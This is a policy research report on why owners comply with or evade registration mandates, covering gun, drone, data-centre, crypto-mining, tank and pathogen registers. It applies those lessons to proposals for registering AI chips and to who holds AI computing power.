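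An operator could therefore count as having reported even if it left out electricity use, the figure the law was mainly about. Of the 186 large Dutch sites, only 44 had public figures for electricity and 47 for water. Gun registers have a similar problem when a collector registers only two of ten rifles. The rates above include incomplete forms, so a rate for complete forms would be lower. The consultants judged that about 77% of the reporting centres across the EU had given plausible figures. Some of the others had entered zeros, and some had reported more electricity for their computers than for the whole building.

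The Netherlands has since stopped publishing individual sites' data and passes them only to the Commission. The Commission has also become more protective of the data. *Data Centre Silence* (2026), an investigation by the European journalists' group Lighthouse Reports, describes freedom of information requests in all 27 EU countries. Authorities refused many of these requests, and the group has filed a complaint under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. If publication was the main obstacle, the Dutch reports on 2025, which were due in May 2026, should show a clear improvement. The reports on 2024 cannot test this, because confidentiality concerns also compromised that round, according to Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026).

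Reporting was also difficult for "colocation" data centres, where one company runs the building and rents space and power to tenants, who bring their own servers. The operator has the duty to report, but the tenants hold some of the required data. One operator told Dietrich that several hyperscalers and corporate clients had refused contract clauses requiring them to supply it. Some tenants believed that the law applied only to the operator. Another operator was considering sending tenants a general letter asking for data, hoping that nobody would answer.

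Colocation explains incomplete reports better than missing ones. Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, one of the two institutes behind the Commission's report, said in Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* that colocation mainly affects data about the computers, and that operators can more easily supply a building's electricity and water use. A colocation operator could have sent a partial report, as many did. Colocation sites made up 54% of the sites that reported.

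Some operators had misunderstood the rule. Dietrich thought many companies with a data centre for their own use wrongly believed the first deadline had moved to May 2025, partly because the authorities had already changed the date once. Others ran into technical faults, especially when they tried to upload data about many sites at once.

Operators may also have expected the data to lead to tougher rules. The industry association had warned in its guide that the Commission might follow the first reports with minimum performance standards. In October 2026 the Commission was consulting on such standards and had proposed a common rating scheme, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). Gun owners similarly argue that registration leads to bans. The argument is weaker for data centres, because they are large buildings with grid connections,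 and their owners can't expect to escape a future standard by staying out of a database.

### Cryptocurrency miners in Russia

Cryptocurrency miners earn digital coins by processing transactions on specialised computers that use a lot of electricity. Russia legalised mining in late 2024 and required companies and sole traders that mine to register with the Federal Tax Service. Individuals don't have to register if they use no more than 6,000 kWh a month, according to www1.ru's *Over 1,000 miners registered in the Federal Tax Service register* (2025). That is a constant load of about 8 kW, enough for two or three machines. All miners must report the coins they receive each month, and registered miners must also disclose their wallet addresses and transactions.

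More than 1,000 Russian crypto miners had registered by late May 2025. In June the deputy finance minister, Ivan Chebeskov, said only 30% of miners were on the register, according to crypto.news' *Only 30% of Russian crypto miners registered, says Finance Ministry*. He didn't explain how the ministry had estimated the total. The two figures imply about 3,300 miners in total.

The number of registered miners has grown since, but the percentage registered has hardly changed. Tassev, in *Russia targets crypto miners with over 1,300 operators added to tax register*, reported a slightly higher count, and in October 2025 Chebeskov repeated the figure of around 30%. CryptoRank's later, undated *More than 5,500 new miners register crypto operations with Russia's tax service* puts the register at over 5,500 miners, including 1,500 companies, and estimates that two thirds of operations remain unregistered.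 This implies a total of about 16,500, five times the earlier total.

The number of miners probably did not rise fivefold in such a short time. The early counts may have covered only companies, in which case the growth from 1,000 to 1,300 to 1,500 was modest and the other 4,000 were sole traders and individuals whom officials had not counted before. Or the 30% may be a round guess that officials kept repeating. Either way, the percentage does not show whether compliance rose or fell.

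Tax was the obvious deterrent, since the register was meant to bring miners out of the informal economy and tax them. Registering also let Russia's financial monitoring agency, Rosfinmonitoring, follow a miner's transactions. Many miners probably also had reason to fear that registering would raise questions about how they got their machines. Ultramining's *30% of Russian Miners Registered Officially* (2025) reports that the ministry was working with the customs service on an amnesty for mining equipment that had entered through "parallel channels", meaning without the manufacturer's consent. The ministry was also still planning penalties for illegal mining, so miners who did not register in the first year risked relatively little.

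Russia also has a register of the mining machines themselves, which makes it the closest existing precedent for registering computing hardware. The energy ministry, the tax service and the digital ministry built it together, and by July 2025 they had introduced it in regions with a lot of mining, according to The Block's *Russia rolls out crypto mining equipment registry amid crackdown on illegal miners* (2025). The authorities wanted to track power use and support taxation and enforcement, including in regions that had banned mining. They do not appear to have published how many machines the register contains or how many it should contain, so its compliance rate can't be calculated. Miners in regions with a ban presumably can't register a machine they are using without admitting to an offence.

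### The American survey of miners

In January 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. It called this an emergency survey, which let it skip the usual public consultation. The agency had identified 137 mining sites and estimated that mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity, according to DatacenterDynamics' *US DOE cancels plan to survey crypto miners' electricity use, deletes data*.

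Riot Platforms, the country's largest bitcoin miner, and an industry group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued on 22 February. They argued that the survey would force miners to reveal proprietary information and that the EIA had no authority to collect it, according to Earthjustice's *Texas Bitcoin Miners Don't Have to Report Energy Usage*. The court postponed the deadline by 14 days. On 1 March the government settled and withdrew the survey, according to Fortune's *Department of Energy drops emergency survey of Bitcoin miners after legal backlash* (2024). The government also deleted the data. Nobody knows what share of the 137 sites would have answered.

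A few well-funded cryptocurrency miners took eight days to stop the Energy Information Administration's survey of the industry's electricity use, including for miners who might have answered. The hobbyist who challenged drone registration needed 17 months to win. The agency had made the miners' case easier by skipping consultation, and it later started again through the ordinary procedure, according to Inside Climate News' *US Government Launches New Attempt to Gather Data on Electricity Usage*. An unpopular rule for individuals, by contrast, usually stays in force while most of them ignore it.

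### Tanks, transformers and pathogens

In 1984 Congress told owners of underground tanks containing petrol or hazardous chemicals to notify a state agency of each tank's age, size, type, location and use. Notices for existing tanks were due by May 1986, and an owner who knowingly failed to notify risked a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per tank. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the detailed rule on 8 November 1985 (EPA 2014). At about that time Congress estimated that there were two million tanks.

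The law also required each state to compile inventories from the notices and send the totals to the EPA within 270 days of 17 October 1986, according to the U.S. Code's *Notification*. Those totals should have produced a national count by July 1987, but nobody seems to have published it alongside an estimate of how many tanks owners should have reported. Stephenson (2003), a GAO official, testified in *Recommendations for Improving the Underground Storage Tank Program* that there were 693,107 regulated tanks in 2001. That is 35% of two million, but it is not a compliance rate, because owners had 15 years in which to dig up or close old tanks and the two million may include tanks that the law exempted.

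Some owners did not know what equipment they had. In 1989 the Defense Department listed 30,692 underground tanks that were subject to federal or state rules. GAO's *Hazardous Materials* reported that the number was doubtful, largely because historical records were lacking. The notification deadline had passed three years earlier, and the department had no tax to avoid and no obvious reason to hide its tanks. An organisation with thousands of sites can fail to report equipment because no one in it has a complete list.

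The EPA's register of transformers has an unreliable count and no estimate of the total. Some older transformers contain PCBs, toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in insulating fluid. A 1998 rule required owners to register these transformers, including spares in storage, by paper form or letter by 28 December that year, and made it illegal to use an unregistered one. The EPA admits in its *PCB Transformer Database Headings and Definitions* (2019) that it left some registrations out of its table because of inaccuracies in earlier updates. The table, *PCB Transformer Database* (2019), lists dozens of transformers at a Californian air force base with registration dates in 2006, so either the base registered them more than seven years late or the dates are wrong.

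In 2002, after the previous year's anthrax attacks, Congress required laboratories to declare whether they had any "select agents", the germs and toxins that the government considers most dangerous as weapons. The government mailed a form to about 190,000 facilities, according to *Required Notification of Possession/Non-Possession of Select Agents Deadline* (2002), a notice from BIO, the biotechnology industry's association. Each facility had to name a responsible official, who would declare possession or non-possession by 10 September, or by 8 October for livestock diseases. CDC published its *Preliminary Guidance for Notification of Possession of Select Agents* (2002) on 12 July, only about two months before the first deadline.

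When facilities with nothing to declare must also reply, the government can identify those that have not complied. A laboratory that returned no form had violated the requirement, whatever was in its freezers, and the government had its address. In New York, by contrast, the state could not tell whether a person who filed no form owned an assault weapon. The government could also easily calculate the response rate, because it knew how many facilities it had mailed, but it does not appear to have published the number of replies. Even a high response rate would not have shown that laboratories answered truthfully, and the government had to process a great many empty declarations to find the few that declared anything.

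### Large and small firms

None of these cases provides compliance rates by firm size. The closest is the Commission's breakdown of the EU data centres that reported.

| Installed computing power | Data centres that reported |
|---|---|
| 100 to 500 kW | 101 |
| 500 kW to 1 MW | 140 |
| 1 to 2 MW | 185 |
| 2 to 10 MW | 217 |
| Over 10 MW | 55 |
| Not stated | 72 |

Without the total number of data centres in each band, these counts don't show whether large sites were more likely to report. A rough alternative is to compare the share of sites that reported with their share of total computing capacity. If large sites had been more likely to report, the share of capacity would be clearly higher.

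The reported capacity can't be used directly. The average site claimed 17 MW, but its computers consumed only 15.5 million kWh in the year, a constant load of under 2 MW. That would be a tenth of capacity, whereas the medians imply nearly half. Some operators probably entered watts instead of kilowatts. Electricity use gives a more believable estimate. The roughly 740 sites that reported it had a combined average load of about 1.3 GW, which implies about 2.6 GW of equipment if it ran at half of capacity. Enlit's *Europe's data centres industry on brink of unprecedented expansion* cites an industry estimate of 10.5 GW for Europe in 2023, so the sites that reported had about a quarter of the total.

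That is slightly below the 30% or so of sites that reported. The share for the EU alone would be higher, because the industry's figure probably includes Britain and other non-members. The electricity data may also contain errors. Still, if the biggest owners had been the most compliant, the reports should have covered a larger share of capacity than of sites, and there is no sign that they did. Dietrich's account of hyperscalers refusing to report would explain why.

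Small operators had different reasons for not complying. Hinterholzer said that older and smaller sites especially were not yet equipped to measure what the directive requires, and the companies that misread the deadline mostly ran data centres only for their own use. A clearer letter or a cheap meter would help these operators but would not persuade a hyperscaler whose lawyers had read the directive and objected to it.

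However, the size of a site is not a reliable guide to the size of its owner. A hyperscaler may rent a single hall, and a regional bank may have a large data centre. The Russian figures do not solve this problem, because they separate companies from other miners only among those who registered.

The tank programme suggests that small firms struggle most when a duty costs money. The law told the EPA to consider small businesses when it designed the notification form, which was cheap to fill in. A later rule made owners show that they could pay for a leak, usually through insurance. *Underground Petroleum Storage Tank Owners' Ability to Comply*, a review of that rule, found that many small firms were unlikely to qualify for insurance and would have to rely on state funds. Large owners could also fall short on expensive duties. The Defense Department, one of the country's largest tank owners,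 met leak-testing standards for only 41% of its tanks at first and 78% by 1990, and GAO attributed its limited progress on other tank problems mainly to a lack of funding.

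## What raised and lowered compliance across the cases

The table compares eleven registration or surrender schemes. N is the estimated number of items or owners that the law covered. Each compliance rate is a range, calculated by dividing the number registered or surrendered by the highest and lowest estimates of N that are not plainly wrong.

| Case | Count | N | Rate | Penalty | Cost or payment | What the state already knew | Owners' main fear |
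|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, long-gun registry, 2003 | 5.89 million guns | 7.46 to 11.3 million | 52% to 79% | Minor offence at first, prison for repeat offenders | Small fee | Most owners' names | Confiscation |
| Quebec, 2019, before the deadline | under 285,000 guns | 1.6 to 1.9 million | 15% to 18% | Fine | Free | No list of long guns | A repeat of the federal registry |
| New York, 2014 | 44,485 guns | 430,000 to 1 million | 4% to 10% | Misdemeanour | Free | No usable list | Confiscation |
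| Connecticut, 2013 | 50,242 guns | 115,000 to 400,000 | 13% to 44% | Felony | Notary and thumbprint | Dealers' sales reports | Confiscation |
| US hobby drones, 2020 | 1.1 million people | 1.5 million drones to 2.7 million people | 41% to 93% | $27,500, or up to three years in prison | $5 | Nothing | Little |
| New Zealand buyback, 2019–20 | 61,332 guns | 69,000 to 172,500 | 36% to 89% | Criminal offence | 25% to 95% of a base price | 15,037 of the guns | Low payment, data leaks |
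| Illinois, 2023 | 29,357 people | 240,000 to 480,000 | 6% to 12% | Misdemeanour, then felony | Online form | Gun owners' names | Confiscation |
| US pistol braces, 2023 | 255,162 applications | 3 to 7 million | 4% to 9% | Up to ten years in prison | $200 tax waived | Nothing | Federal list and restrictions |
| Canada, banned guns, 2026 | 68,793 guns | 166,555 to 518,000 | 13% to 41% | None during the amnesty | Compensation | 110,292 of the guns | Losing the gun unpaid |
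| EU data centres, 2025 | 608 sites | 1,100 to 2,199 | 28% to 55% | None in most countries | Staff time | Incomplete directories | Publication of company data |
| Russian crypto miners, 2025 | 1,000 to 5,500 | 3,300 to 16,500 | about 30% | Not yet in force | Tax | Unclear | Tax and customs questions |

The table leaves out New Zealand's new register because many owners have until 2028 to comply. It also leaves out some very high estimates of gun numbers. Garry Breitkreuz, the MP who drafted the bill to repeal Canada's long-gun registry, estimated from import and export data that Canadians had 16.5 to 21 million guns, according to *More guns, fewer owners* (2012), a newspaper article copied on the blog Democracy Astray. That would be seven to nine guns per owner, whereas owners in the government's survey reported about three. Even on his numbers, Canada's compliance rate in 2003 would be 28%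 to 36%, well above New York's.

The table's eleven cases are enough to rank explanations but too few and too different to prove any of them, since rifles, toys and data centres have little in common. The rates for pistol braces and for Canada's 2026 scheme leave out owners who obeyed the law in another way. Journalists and lobby groups also have more reason to write about a register that few people join, so the American gun laws in the table may have had lower compliance than a typical mandate. Canada's long-gun registry clearly had higher compliance than New York, Illinois or the brace rule, but most of the ranges overlap, and Connecticut, the EU data centres and Canada's 2026 scheme could go in any order.

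The differences in compliance across the cases are best explained by what owners expected to lose by registering and whether the state already knew what they had, and least well by the size of the penalty.

### Penalties and the chance of being caught

The threat of a long prison sentence did not ensure a high registration rate. The brace rule threatened ten years in prison, but owners applied to register at most 9% of the braces, although many others may have complied by throwing the brace away. The law also allowed prison sentences for drone hobbyists who failed to register, but most of them had probably never heard of the penalty.

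New York and Connecticut are the two most similar cases. Connecticut treated failure to register as a more serious crime and had a higher compliance rate. But Connecticut's police also had dealers' reports of past sales, and most of New York's counties had passed resolutions against the law. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference in compliance was due to the penalty, the records or the opposition.

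The risk of a felony conviction does worry some people. Joel Cramer, the Connecticut gun dealer, registered partly because he could otherwise lose his right to vote and to have any guns, according to *New Gun Law Poses New Questions About Those Who Break It* (Cohen, 2014). His income also depended on selling guns, so he had much more to lose than somebody with one rifle.

The table is a poor test of whether the chance of being caught affects compliance, because that chance was low in almost every case. In Canada, for example, The Christian Science Monitor's *Canadians defy stereotype and break gun-control rules* reports that the protester Oscar Lacombe went to the Edmonton police hoping to be the first person charged with having an unregistered rifle, and they told him to go home.

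The estimated cost of not registering a drone was lower than the registration fee. The FAA imposed 67 civil penalties for drone violations of all kinds in just over five years, or about 13 a year. Even if every penalty had been for failing to register and had been the maximum $27,500, the expected cost for each of the 1.1 million hobbyists would have been about 33 cents a year. Registering cost $5 for three years, or $1.67 a year. A hobbyist who knew these odds and cared only about money would not have registered, yet probably at least half did. They either greatly overestimated the risk or had other reasons to comply.

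### Effort, fees and payment

Compliance was not consistently higher where registration was cheaper or simpler. The Post-Journal noted that registration in New York was free and relatively simple, but the compliance rate there was at most 10%. Connecticut required a thumbprint and a notary's signature and had a higher rate. Canadians used paper forms and some paid a fee, but their rate was the highest of any gun register in the table.

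Canada also gave owners another six months to do the paperwork if they sent the government a letter saying they intended to register. According to ITBusiness.ca, 1.4 million of the 1.9 million licensed owners had registered, and the government had received 70,000 such letters. That left about 430,000 who had done neither, though some of them may no longer have had a gun. If paperwork had been the main obstacle, more of them would probably have sent a letter.

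Legal status matters more to people who, like Cramer, want to shoot the gun away from home. But this gave most Canadian owners little incentive to register. In GPC Research's 2001 survey, 61% said they used their gun once a year or less, up from 43% in 1999. Canadian owners still registered at a much higher rate than New Yorkers, so lawful use can't be the main reason for the difference.

The effect of payment is hard to isolate because New Zealand and Canada paid only owners who gave up the gun. Both governments offered money for guns already on record. Soon after the deadline, New Zealand owners had surrendered or declared 95% of those guns, while Canadian owners had declared at most 62%, or 68% if businesses held about 9,000 of the guns on record. Payment doesn't explain that gap. New Zealand's single, firm deadline might, since Canada had moved its own several times, but Canadian owners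 were also waiting for a Supreme Court case.

The best evidence that payment raises compliance comes from gun shops. Canadian businesses claimed compensation for more than five times as many banned guns as the official estimate implied they held. A shop can't sell a banned rifle, so almost any payment is better than keeping it, whereas a private owner may want the rifle itself.

### Awareness, and letters to suspected evaders

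Ignorance of the law probably explains most of the missing drone registrations. Some owners who appear to be refusing to register are just late. In California in 1990, press coverage of how few guns had been registered set off a rush of applications. In Illinois, another 6,200 people registered in the month after the deadline, according to WBEZ, a fifth as many as had registered on time.

But telling people about a rule raises compliance much less if they object to it. Canada notified every licence holder about its 2026 scheme, yet owners declared at most 41% of the banned guns. Drone hobbyists got hardly any notice and complied at a higher rate, presumably because registering didn't require them to give up anything they cared about.

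The best evidence on what a direct letter can achieve comes from *Testing Enforcement Strategies in the Field* (Fellner, Sausgruber and Traxler, 2009), which reports a randomised experiment run with the Austrian agency that collects the television licence fee. Households with a television must register and pay an annual fee (€206 to €263 in 2005). The agency compares its register with the national database of residents and writes to people at addresses where nobody seems to pay. Inspectors visit those who don't reply, and evaders risk a fine of up to €2,180.

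In autumn 2005 the researchers randomly assigned 50,498 suspected evaders to receive one of six letters or, in 2,586 cases, no letter. Every letter came with the same reply form, prepaid envelope and summary of the law. Half of the letters added a threat that an inspector would call and that the recipient could face legal consequences and considerable costs. Some letters also made the moral appeal that evaders harm honest households, and others stated that 94% of households had registered.

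Within 50 days, 7.67% of the people the agency wrote to had registered, compared with 0.81% of those who got no letter. The wording of the letter mattered much less, as shown in the table, which gives registrations as a share of delivered letters.

| Letter | Without the threat | With the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Standard text | 8.62% | 9.67% |
| Standard text and the 94% figure | 8.23% | 9.70% |
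| Standard text and moral appeal | 8.19% | 9.32% |

The threat raised registrations by about one percentage point, which was statistically significant. The moral appeal and the 94% figure had no significant effect overall. The 94% figure may have raised registrations slightly where evasion was common, but that result was fragile.

The letter made registering easier and showed people that the agency suspected them. A follow-up survey found that the letters raised people's estimates of the risk of detection, so at least part of the effect probably came from fear of getting caught. The headline figure understates the effect among actual evaders, because the list included many people whose households already paid. Excluding people who proved this or reported having no television or radio raises the registration rate to about 13% of delivered letters. Still, 58% of recipients never replied, although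 the law required them to.

Connecticut could have sent similar letters to people who had bought military-style rifles from dealers. Suppose owners had not registered 150,000 of 200,000 covered guns. If letters had reached all of those owners and worked as well as in Austria, they would have brought in about 10,000 more guns and raised the registration rate from 25% to 30%. The gain would probably have been smaller after the deadline, because a Connecticut owner who replied would have confessed to a felony, while an Austrian who replied owed the fee and perhaps some months of back payments. Sending letters before the deadline or during an amnesty avoids that problem.

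Fellner and colleagues acknowledge that letters have also failed elsewhere. When tax authorities in Minnesota warned some taxpayers that an audit was likely, people on low and middle incomes reported slightly more income, but people on high incomes reported less. A deterrent letter to Australian taxpayers had no significant effect.

### Fear of confiscation and organised opposition

Opponents of nearly all the gun laws argued that registration could lead to confiscation. Sam Paredes of Gun Owners of California told the Los Angeles Times in 2018 that it ultimately would. In an NRA-ILA article, a critic of Canada's registry called a register "a blueprint" for a government that later decides to confiscate guns.

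Canadians heard the argument that registration leads to confiscation, and most of them registered anyway, so that fear can't be enough on its own to make a register fail. The argument is more persuasive when the government has just banned the item. New York, Connecticut and Illinois all required owners to register guns that people could no longer buy, and the brace rule put owners under a much stricter law. By contrast, Canada's registry covered every ordinary hunting rifle, and the drone rule banned nothing.

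Quebec doesn't fit this pattern. Its register covered the same ordinary long guns as the federal one and was easier to use, but its compliance rate was far lower. That counts against the effort of registering as the explanation for low compliance. Quebec also gave owners less time and threatened milder penalties, so its low rate doesn't show that distrust was the cause.

Organised opposition occurred in both successful and unsuccessful cases. In Canada, former police officer Bruce Hutton founded an association that urged owners to disobey the Firearms Act. According to NRA-ILA, officials still reported that about 1.8 million of 2.2 million owners had applied for a licence by the deadline, after a rush in the last month. In New York, hundreds of protesters gathered to burn more than a thousand registration forms, according to *Despite Cuomo’s Efforts, SAFE Act Data Will Be Made Available To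 Public* (America's 1st Freedom, 2015). The forms were blank and easy to replace, so the protest itself prevented few registrations.

Opponents may have had more influence over what owners believed others were doing. The same article cited estimates that New Yorkers had registered only 3,000 to 5,000 guns, but the police count released a month later was about nine to fifteen times as high. While the state refused to publish its count, an owner deciding whether to file late would have heard only that almost nobody had registered. The Austrian result on the 94% figure suggests that correcting such beliefs has a small effect at best, and even New York's true figure would not have reassured anyone.

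Compliance in Illinois was poor across the whole state, including in places where the law was presumably more popular, so local opposition doesn't explain the result. The lowest rates were in rural southern counties, according to WBEZ, but even in McLean, the county with the highest rate, only 1.8% of licensed gun owners registered. If just a tenth of the county's licensed owners had a covered gun, compliance there would still have been only 18%.

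### Records that the state already has

New Zealand provides the clearest comparison because the same ban, prices and deadline applied to all the guns. Compliance was 95% for guns that police had on record and could have been as low as 32% for the others, though owners of recorded guns may have been more cooperative to begin with.

Records of who has the goods are not enough to make owners comply. Connecticut's police had dealers' sales reports but apparently never wrote to the buyers. By 2006 Canadians had re-registered only about half of the guns in an older federal register. In 2026 the Canadian government knew who had the formerly restricted rifles, but an amnesty protected those owners from prosecution.

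Tax returns offer a much larger comparison. The latest American edition is Johnson, Rose and Rosenbaum (2024), in *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022*, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, published in October 2024. The IRS has delayed the next one, and the 2022 estimate was still the latest in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. The tax gap is the difference between the tax that people owe and the tax that they pay voluntarily and on time. The IRS put it at $696 billion for 2022, or 15% of all the tax owed. Misreporting depends heavily on what third parties tell the agency:

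| Type of income | Share of income misreported |
|---|---|
| An employer or other payer reports it and withholds tax, as with wages | 1% |
| A third party reports it but does not withhold tax | 6% |
| Third parties report little or nothing, as with many sole traders | 55% |

Most of the improvement in tax compliance comes from third-party reporting, since withholding lowers the misreporting rate by only another five percentage points. Income that third parties barely report accounts for $179 billion of the tax gap, about a quarter of the total.

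These figures are weaker evidence than the Austrian experiment because nobody assigned people to types of income at random. Sole traders have more complicated accounts than employees, and some may have chosen self-employment partly because they could hide income. The percentages come from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, and the IRS assumes that behaviour has not changed since. The IRS also has to estimate income that the auditors missed. GAO recommended improvements to how it does this, and the IRS is working on a new method. A different adjustment could change the 55% considerably, but that figure would have to be nine times the true rate to erase the gap with income that third parties report.

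The percentages also measure the share of income that is misreported, not the share of taxpayers who misreport it. This makes them similar to compliance rates counted by item, so they are a better guide to a collector who registers two rifles out of ten than to an owner who never registers.

### Deterrence and legitimacy

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people weigh the gains from breaking a law against the chance and severity of punishment. Applied to registration, an owner complies if

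pF + B > E + qV

where p is the chance of being caught, F the cost of the penalty, B the benefit of having the item lawfully, E the effort and fees, q the chance that registering leads to losing the item later, and V its value.

New York's figures show how little a penalty can matter when owners decide whether to register. By 2019 police had reportedly made 11 arrests for failing to register. The lowest estimate implies about 200,000 unregistered owners, so the chance of arrest was roughly 1 in 18,000. Suppose an owner thinks registering a $1,000 rifle creates a 5% chance of losing it, an expected loss of $50. Ignoring the effort of registering and the value of being able to use the rifle lawfully, the penalty would have to be as bad as losing about $900,000 to outweigh that loss, and for most people a misdemeanour conviction is not that bad.

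*Why People Obey the Law* (1990), by the psychologist Tom Tyler, draws on interviews with people in Chicago. It argues that people obey mainly because they believe that the authorities have a right to make the rules and that they apply them fairly, and less because they fear punishment.

Becker's and Tyler's accounts both predict low compliance with an unpopular register that is rarely enforced, so the results in New York and Illinois don't show which account is right. The accounts differ on who will register. Becker's predicts that registrants will be owners who need legal status for their goods, owners the state already knows about, and owners who overestimate the risk of punishment. Tyler's predicts that they will be owners who accept the government's authority, regardless of that risk. Anyone with a list of registrants could test this by surveying them, but no such survey seems to exist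 for New York or Illinois.

The two accounts also imply different remedies. If Becker is right, a credible letter or a few well-publicised inspections should raise registration even among people who hate the law. If Tyler is right, those measures will do little when owners consider the law illegitimate, and may harden them against it. Fair procedures and promises that the state keeps should help more.

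The Austrian letters support Becker, since the threat raised compliance and the moral appeal didn't. But the letters went to people the agency suspected of evasion, in a country where 94% of households had already registered. As Fellner and colleagues note, people who break a rule may not share the moral view behind it, so the result doesn't show that morals are irrelevant to everyone else. Drone registration fits Tyler better, because many hobbyists signed up even though the real risk of punishment was close to zero.

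The evidence from New Zealand's recorded guns is consistent with both accounts. Their owners knew that the police could visit, and they had already accepted police supervision when they applied for permission to have the guns. To distinguish between the accounts, the police would have needed to tell a random half of the owners of unrecorded guns that they might be inspected.

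## What the record implies for registering AI chips

Most of the gun and drone owners in the earlier cases had only a few items each, but ownership of AI chips is much more concentrated. Seven companies held about three quarters of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a government that could reach all seven would need to contact only them to cover most of it. The rest is spread among many smaller owners, some of whom got their chips through smugglers. Most proposals for a chip register deal with new chips, and only a few cover the chips that owners already have.

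### Proposals since 2023

The idea of tracking AI chips dates back to at least 2023. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes tracking each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction, citing work from that year by Shavit and by Fist and Grunewald.

Such proposals usually put the duty on the companies that make and sell chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an international register of new chips bound for AI supercomputers. Producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, and manufacturers would add a physical identifier to each chip, although the paper does not settle how to do this cheaply. Few people could evade the register by making untraced "ghost chips", because advanced chip plants are hard to build. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts fewer than two dozen plants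 that could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, and rates a register as feasible in the near term.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central database of each chip's serial number, past owners, location and declared use. Certified auditors would regularly visit large data centres to check that the chips were being used as declared.

A register that records chips only as they leave the factory misses every chip that left before the register began. To include those chips, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes requiring owners and data-centre operators to register what they have. It also proposes a second register for data centres, including those that have no AI chips now but could install them later. One possible threshold for that register is a power draw of 1 MW, enough for about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and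 thousands to tens of thousands of sites might exceed it. Another 2025 paper proposed a census of older chips that would instead begin with manufacturers' records.

### The American duty to report computing clusters

The United States briefly required owners to report AI hardware they already had. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Because the order covered possession, it applied to existing clusters.

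The order set an interim threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data centre with fast internal networking. That is roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. In September 2024 the department published a draft rule that would have required quarterly reports. It expected at most about 15 companies to meet the thresholds for clusters or for training large models. The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

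The department does not appear to have published how many cluster owners reported, so the order's compliance rate is unknown. Officials could have telephoned all 15 companies, so compliance would probably have been nearly complete. But the threshold left out nearly everyone except the largest firms, and an owner could have stayed below it by splitting its chips between two sites.

### Chip-location bills in December 2026

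The bill closest to becoming law was the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop people smuggling AI chips to China. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already contained it, along with two other bills on chip exports. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put all three in the final text. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace, in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), that Trump would have to sign almost anything in it.

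The Chip Security Act would not create a register. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the text that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Hardware, software, and periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site would all count. Eastland reports that the three bills changed little in the final negotiations.

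The duty would not apply to chips inside the United States, and would apply to chips already abroad only when someone re-exported or transferred them. For chips that owners already have, the act would therefore work like New Zealand's firearms register, which requires owners to register when they buy or sell a gun.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers including Nvidia, called the location-check requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do the checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster and the association both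 have an interest in the answer. For chips already sold, the harder question is whether owners would install the software. They could decline the update, as drone owners could have declined a software lock.

A separate Commerce Department rule covers some chips that never move. Since 19 November 2026, a data-centre operator abroad may need a licence to start using chips already on site to supply significant computing power to a company based in China (Kasanmascheff 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Without a register of the chips at each site, the department must rely mostly on operators to apply.

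| Proposal or rule | Who reports | What they report | Chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Anyone with a very large cluster | Location and computing power | Covered |
| *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | Makers, sellers and resellers | Transfers | Not covered |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Makers, then each holder | Serial number, owners, location, use | Not clearly covered |
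| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Owners and data-centre operators | Chips owned and their location | Covered |
| Chip Security Act, March 2026 text | Depends on the Commerce Department | Inspections, attestations or location signals | Only on re-export or transfer abroad |

### Who holds AI chips

The best public estimates of who owns AI computing power come from Epoch AI, a research group. It uses chip makers' accounts, analysts' reports and company statements, and measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that could do the same number of 8-bit operations per second. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

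| Holder, end of 2025 | Estimated holding |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% of the world total |
| CoreWeave, a specialised AI cloud company | 852,000 H100-equivalents, about 4% |
| xAI, Elon Musk's AI company | 550,000 H100-equivalents, about 2.5% |
| Tesla (September 2025) | 120,000 H100-equivalents, about 0.5% |
| Chinese buyers of Nvidia chips through official channels | 400,000 H100-equivalents, about 2% |
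| Chinese buyers of smuggled chips | 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% |
| Universities and individuals | no separate estimate |

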